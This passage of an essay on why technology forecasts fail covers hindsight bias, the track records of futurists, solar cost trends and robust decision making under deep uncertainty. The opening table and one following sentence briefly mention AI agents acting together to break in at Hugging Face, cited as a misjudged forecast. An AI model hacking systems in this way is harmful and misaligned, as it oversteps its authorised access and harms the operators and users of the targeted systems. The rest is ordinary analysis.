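| Drones | Fewer, costlier aircraft (Pentagon, 2013) | Cheap phone parts and wartime demand | Scharre and Work; Hammes came closest | Misjudged | Prices of parts; a contest over jamming |
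| Hugging Face | AI break-in around 2028 (Metaculus, 2025) | Skilled agents, impossible tasks and a message board | Many expected a break-in, but not a group like this one | Misjudged; exact form perhaps unimagined | Growing hacking skill |

A forecaster can spot a removed constraint like the missile's by listing the constraints behind a pessimistic forecast and finding out who is working on each one. Shale gas and small drones combined parts that people could already buy, so forecasters had no discovery to wait for. They could instead have looked for signs that the parts multiplied one another's effects.

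In the data-centre case, the new demand for electricity came from another field, AI. The International Energy Agency (IEA), which advises governments and is separate from the American EIA, expects data centres to account for more than half of the growth in US electricity demand over the next decade. But PV Tech's *Economic and demographic trends to create opportunities for solar* reports that the IEA expects them to account for less than 10% of global growth between 2024 and 2030. Leaving out AI would therefore have little effect on a forecast of world demand but a large effect on a forecast for a utility in Virginia.

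Drones also faced opponents who adapted. Trends are least useful against such opponents, because they are looking for ways to disrupt the trends. At Hugging Face, many agents acted together, so researchers would have had to test them in groups.

### Hindsight and the choice of cases

People write about cases like these because the forecasts failed, so the cases can't show how often interactions ruin forecasts. Suppose 80 of every 100 forecasts concern technologies that interact strongly with others, and half of forecasts fail with or without such interactions. Interactions would then appear in 40 of the 50 failures and 40 of the 50 successes. Someone who studied only the failures could easily blame the interactions, even though they made no difference to the failure rate.

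Searching for failed forecasts also misses true unknown unknowns, because nobody writes a forecast about an outcome they haven't imagined. All five cases in the table mainly involved outcomes that forecasters considered but misjudged, which may reflect how people find cases rather than how common each kind of surprise is.

Knowing the outcome also distorts judgement. In 1975 Baruch Fischhoff, one of the psychologists behind the fault-tree experiments, published a study in which students read about a war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal in 1814. Students who weren't told the result gave probabilities for four possible outcomes, and put a British victory at about 34%. Others, who were told that the British had won, judged from the same account that the probability had been about 57%. Groups told that a different outcome had happened gave that one a higher probability instead. In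 a second experiment, Fischhoff asked people who knew the outcome to answer as if they did not, but their answers still leaned towards it. Knowing the outcome also changed which facts in the account people thought important.

In a related study, Fischhoff and Ruth Beyth asked students to estimate the chances of various events before President Nixon's visits to China and the Soviet Union in 1972. For events they believed had happened, most students later remembered giving higher probabilities than they had. Warning people about this hindsight bias does little to reduce it. Slovic and Fischhoff found that having people explain how a different result could have come about helped more.

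Dated documents protect against false memories, but a historian still has to choose among them. In the comments on the LessWrong forum post *Futurism's Track Record*, one reader points out that Murray Leinster's 1946 story "A Logic Named Joe" has networked home computers and something like a search engine. Another replies that magazines printed so much science fiction that some story would fit almost any invention. If 1,000 stories each had a 1% chance of matching a later invention by luck, about ten would match.

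A better test is what else the same people predicted. The committee that linked missiles to the power of their warheads also hoped for atomic propulsion, and Hammes expected 3D printers to produce drones by the thousand. Another reader of the LessWrong post describes the many predictions that airships would capture cities and sink navies. These predictions failed because of details such as frame strength and wind drag. At the time, these combinations could have looked as promising as the ones that worked.

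### Whether past futurists did well

Choosing a group of forecasters gives a fairer sample than choosing a group of failures. Karnofsky (2022), in *The track record of futurists seems fine*, looked at Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein, whom he chose because they were famous for their science fiction, not for being right about the future. The consultancy Arb Research searched 475 files, about a third of their non-fiction, for predictions and hired people to score them. Karnofsky considered only predictions that looked at least 30 years ahead.

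By his count, Asimov and Clarke were right about half the time and Heinlein about 35% of the time. He was most impressed by Asimov, who predicted in 1964 that people would read documents and books on their telephone screens. That same year, RAND's panel imagined newspapers coming out of a printer in the home. Heinlein, who impressed him least, correctly predicted that people would still be looking for a cure for the common cold, but elsewhere predicted that they would have conquered it.

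Karnofsky concluded that these writers were mediocre but far from clueless. Dan Luu's *Futurist prediction methods and accuracy* (2022) judged a different group, futurists from a Wikipedia list, much more harshly. Luu scored Ray Kurzweil at 7%, Michio Kaku at 3% and Patrick Dixon at 10%. Most of the others had made predictions too vague or too distant to score.

Karnofsky and Luu disagree partly because they studied different people. Luu accepts that Asimov, Clarke and Heinlein would still beat the futurists he studied under stricter rules. Karnofsky also left out both near misses and ambiguous predictions, which Arb had put in one category, while Luu left out only the ambiguous ones and counted near misses as wrong. Suppose a writer makes 100 predictions, of which 30 are right, 30 wrong, 20 near misses and 20 ambiguous. Karnofsky's method gives 30 out of 60, or 50%, and Luu's gives 30 out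 of 80, or 38%.

Near misses are the most interesting predictions for studying how technologies interact. When RAND forecast a home newspaper printer, it got the use right but the machine wrong. Karnofsky's method would probably discard this prediction, and Luu's would rate it no higher than a prediction of human hibernation.

Kurzweil's record shows how much depends on the scoring. His business partner Peter Diamandis claimed that 86% of his predictions since the 1990s had come true. In a separate project, volunteers rated 105 predictions that Kurzweil made in 1999 about 2019, from 1 for true to 5 for false. *Dan Luu on futurist predictions*, a reply on LessWrong, combines their ratings in several ways:

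| Rule for counting a prediction as true | Number true, out of 105 |
|---|---|
| Average rating below 1.5 | 3 |
| Median rating of 1 | 6 |
| Average rating below 2 | 8 |
| Most common rating of 1 | 14 |

The same ratings therefore give a success rate anywhere from 3% to 13%. The most common rating for one prediction, about cochlear implants, was 1, but the average was about 2.5 because the raters disagreed about what "very effective" and "widely used" meant.

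Karnofsky and Luu also use track records to answer different questions. Karnofsky wants to know whether such forecasters know anything useful about the distant future, and for that purpose a prediction that comes true a year late is nearly a success. Luu asks whether anyone should rely on the predictions as written. Luu's scores are more useful for planning around a date or a particular product, but they understate what a reader could learn from the predictions about the general direction of change. Neither has a good baseline, and Karnofsky admits that he had to judge for himself how hard the predictions were.

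The dispute matters to Karnofsky because he thinks AI could make this the most important century in history. He believes today's AI forecasters work much harder than the science fiction writers did. Luu replies that putting a probability on a guess does not improve it. His example is a model of when AI might transform the world, which gives a 34% chance by 2100 if computers never improve and 88% if computing power is free and unlimited. A reader of the LessWrong reply answers that computing costs matter less than Luu suggests, because even a ten-million-fold change in them moves the result only from 34% to 78%.

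Luu found better records among people with deep knowledge of a subject, such as the programmer Steve Yegge, who got about half of his predictions right. But most of Yegge's predictions looked only 5 to 10 years ahead. Luu also chose these people from memory because he already thought they had been right, and he acknowledges the risk of bias. Deep knowledge may well help, but to test this he would need a list of experts drawn up before anyone knew how their predictions turned out.

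### Ridley's paradox

Ridley finds it puzzling that innovation looks inevitable afterwards when so few people see it coming. Twenty-one people have good claims to have invented the light bulb, largely independently. He argues that powered flight would have come only a little later if the Wright brothers had died in a glider accident. Inventions that many people reach at about the same time seem like they should be predictable. Yet a colleague's long report on the future of telecoms for The Economist in 1990 left out mobile phones. In 2018, four years before ChatGPT appeared, a House of Lords committee that included Ridley published a report on AI with no mention of large language models.

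He offers three partial answers. Knowledge is spread among many people, so no single expert has enough of it. People also overestimate a technology's effects in the short run and underestimate them in the long run, which he credits to the computer scientist Roy Amara. Finally, small events can have huge consequences, as in chaos theory. This last answer fits badly with his own examples, because if small events mattered that much, the death of the Wright brothers should have changed the history of flight considerably.

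The paradox is weaker once we specify the forecast's horizon. The twenty-one people who tried to make a light bulb all thought one was possible. Simultaneous invention therefore suggests that specialists can predict an invention shortly before it arrives, when the necessary parts exist. It is poor evidence that anyone could have predicted the invention 30 years earlier. For example, the American and Soviet decisions to build intercontinental missiles came six days apart, but both followed the hydrogen bomb.

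An inevitable invention can also have unpredictable uses. Several of Ridley's best examples concern uses, such as the profits from search engines and the role of DNA in criminal trials. *Futurism's Track Record* reports a similar impression of old forecasts. Futurists seemed fairly good at judging what would be technically possible, but they were often too optimistic about timing and poor at foreseeing social effects and commercial success.

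The predictions Ridley quotes are also a selection of failures. He cites Steve Ballmer of Microsoft, who said in 2007 that the iPhone had no chance of a significant market share. But Luu describes 1990s memos in which Microsoft executives correctly expected the web browser to become a more important platform than any operating system.

### Solar power and official projections

The strongest evidence that technology can be predictable comes from costs. In 2013 a solar module cost 82 cents for each watt of capacity, and costs had been falling by about 10% a year. Farmer and Lafond extended that trend to 2030, which gives a central forecast, in 2013 dollars, of

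$$0.82 \times e^{-0.10 \times 17} \approx 0.15$$

or 15 cents. Their formula for the error, which they had tested on other technologies, puts the 95% range at roughly 2 cents to $1.18. The top of this range is about 60 times the bottom, so the forecast is far from precise. It was still useful, because it made a fall in price very likely at a time when the price of coal had shown no long-run trend for over a century.

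Official and academic projections did much worse. Way, Ives and colleagues (2022), in *Empirically grounded technology forecasts and the energy transition*, examined 2,905 projections by nine teams whose models help to inform climate policy. The projections covered the cost of solar power systems between 2010 and 2020. The table shows what each rate of decline would do to a system that cost $100 in 2010:

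| Source of the rate | Fall per year | Cost in 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Average of the 2,905 projections | 2.6% | $77 |
| Limit that no projection reached | 6% | $54 |
| Long-run trend | about 10% | $35 |
| Actual | 15% | $20 |

The simple trend was also too cautious, but much closer. The modellers had limited how fast solar power could spread and set minimum costs for it, and actual costs repeatedly fell below those minimums. Way and colleagues explain that without such limits the models would show solar plants being built implausibly fast. They also acknowledge that the models do better on mature technologies such as fossil fuels.

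Way and colleagues, who include Farmer, use Wright's law, which links cost to experience instead of time:

$$C = C_0 \left(\frac{Q}{Q_0}\right)^{-b}$$

Here $C$ is the cost, $Q$ is everything produced so far, and $b$ measures how quickly cost falls as production accumulates. Suppose each doubling of $Q$ cuts the cost by 20%. Solar output grew by an average of 44% a year for 30 years. If $Q$ grows at that rate, it doubles every 1.9 years and cost falls by about 11% a year. If $Q$ grew by only 10% a year, cost would fall by about 3%. People install more panels as the cost falls, which lowers the cost further, so a forecaster who underestimates either the growth in installations or the fall in cost will probably underestimate both.

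The IEA repeatedly underestimated solar installations. In *A quick investigation of solar PV projections*, Koomey discusses a graph by Auke Hoekstra that compares the agency's main scenario with what happened. Each year the IEA raised its starting point to match the latest figures, then projected that annual installations would stay roughly flat, but they kept growing rapidly.

Way and colleagues' method also has a limit for long-range forecasting. When they tested it on past data, they gave it the amount of solar power that people later installed. The test shows that the method can predict cost when production is known, but someone forecasting in 2010 would have had to predict production too. The method was less accurate for electrolysers, the machines that make hydrogen from water and electricity, because the record was short and erratic.

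### Why a predictable cost leaves its consequences open

Farmer and Lafond made a useful forecast of the cost of solar power but a bad one of how much people would use. They found production less regular than cost. By extending the growth of solar energy, they calculated that it could supply 20% of the world's energy by 2027. They contrasted this with an optimistic IEA scenario in which solar panels supplied 16% of electricity in 2050. By 2024 solar power supplied about 7% of the world's electricity, and electricity is only about a fifth of final energy use, so their extrapolation was far too high. The IEA's figure may still prove too low.

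Consequences often depend on whether one technology becomes cheaper than another, and a modest error in forecasting costs can move the crossover date by years. Farmer and Lafond consider a rival that costs a third as much as solar power and never gets cheaper. If solar costs fall by 10% a year, solar catches up in about 11 years. If the rival's price instead halves unexpectedly, solar takes another 7 years.

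For the same reason, a small change in price can have large effects. Farmer and Lafond point out that fracking's effect on the price of natural gas was tiny compared with the 2,330-fold fall in the price of solar modules since 1956. This effect still mattered because gas, coal and oil compete within a narrow range of prices. The shale boom displaced coal and turned import terminals into export terminals.

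Buyers can also switch to another technology. According to Luu, Dixon correctly predicted in 1998 that phone lines would get cheaper, and concluded that homes would have many of them by 2005. Dixon also expected mobile phones and digital technology to spread quickly, but did not foresee that they would remove the need for extra lines.

Government policy can also change a forecast. In October 2025 the IEA cut its forecast for the growth of renewable power by 2030 from 5,500 gigawatts to 4,600, mainly because the United States was ending tax incentives early and changing other rules, according to RTÉ's *IEA trims renewables outlook as US policy shifts*. pv magazine's *IEA lowers 2025-30 forecast for solar growth* (2025) reports that the agency expected nearly 600 gigawatts of new solar capacity in 2025 and slightly less each year from 2026 to 2028. This solar forecast resembles the flat projections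 that failed before, but policy may make it accurate.

### Choosing without a reliable forecast

Planners face deep uncertainty when they cannot agree on the model, the probabilities or the list of outcomes. Robert Lempert, Steven Popper and Steven Bankes developed robust decision making for such situations and described it in the RAND book *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years* (2003). Planners using this method look for a choice that does acceptably across many futures, rather than the best choice for the most likely one. They use a computer to test each choice in a large number of futures, find the conditions under which the leading choice does badly, and then try to improve it.

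Suppose a company is deciding in 2006 what to build at a port on the Gulf of Mexico. The table gives invented profits in billions of dollars. The figure in brackets is the regret, which is how much less the choice earns than the best choice for that future.

| Choice | Gas is scarce | Supply keeps pace | Gas is abundant | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Import terminal | 10 (0) | 2 (0) | −6 (9) | 9 |
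| Build nothing | 0 (10) | 0 (2) | 0 (3) | 10 |
| Import terminal with room for export equipment | 8 (2) | 1 (1) | 3 (0) | 2 |

If the company gives the three futures probabilities of 70%, 25% and 5%, the plain import terminal has the highest expected profit, at $7.2 billion against $6.0 billion for the flexible one. But the flexible terminal is never more than $2 billion worse than the best choice. It also has the higher expected profit if the chance of abundant gas is above about 16%, assuming the other two futures keep the same relative odds. The managers therefore only have to agree on whether the chance of abundant gas is above or below that threshold.

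The result depends on which futures the planners include. A company that took its futures from EIA's 2006 outlook would have left out the "abundant" column. The plain import terminal would then have had zero regret and looked safe, even though it was the wrong choice.

Planners can partly avoid this by describing futures by their effects instead of their causes. A gas terminal manager who asks what would happen if American gas became very cheap does not need to foresee horizontal drilling, because the scenario covers any cause of cheap gas, including one nobody has imagined. But someone still has to realise that the price might fall that far and that the terminal's profits depend on it.

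AI programs could suggest many more futures than a committee would. However, Pilditch (2024), in *The Reasoning Under Uncertainty Trap*, warns that organisations are turning to language models for this kind of planning with little evidence that the models do it well. The problems are so opaque that users may miss the models' mistakes and then trust the models too much.

Flexibility also costs money. In the future that the company thinks is 70% likely, the room for export equipment would lower its profit by $2 billion, and its managers would have to explain to shareholders why they had paid for space they never used.
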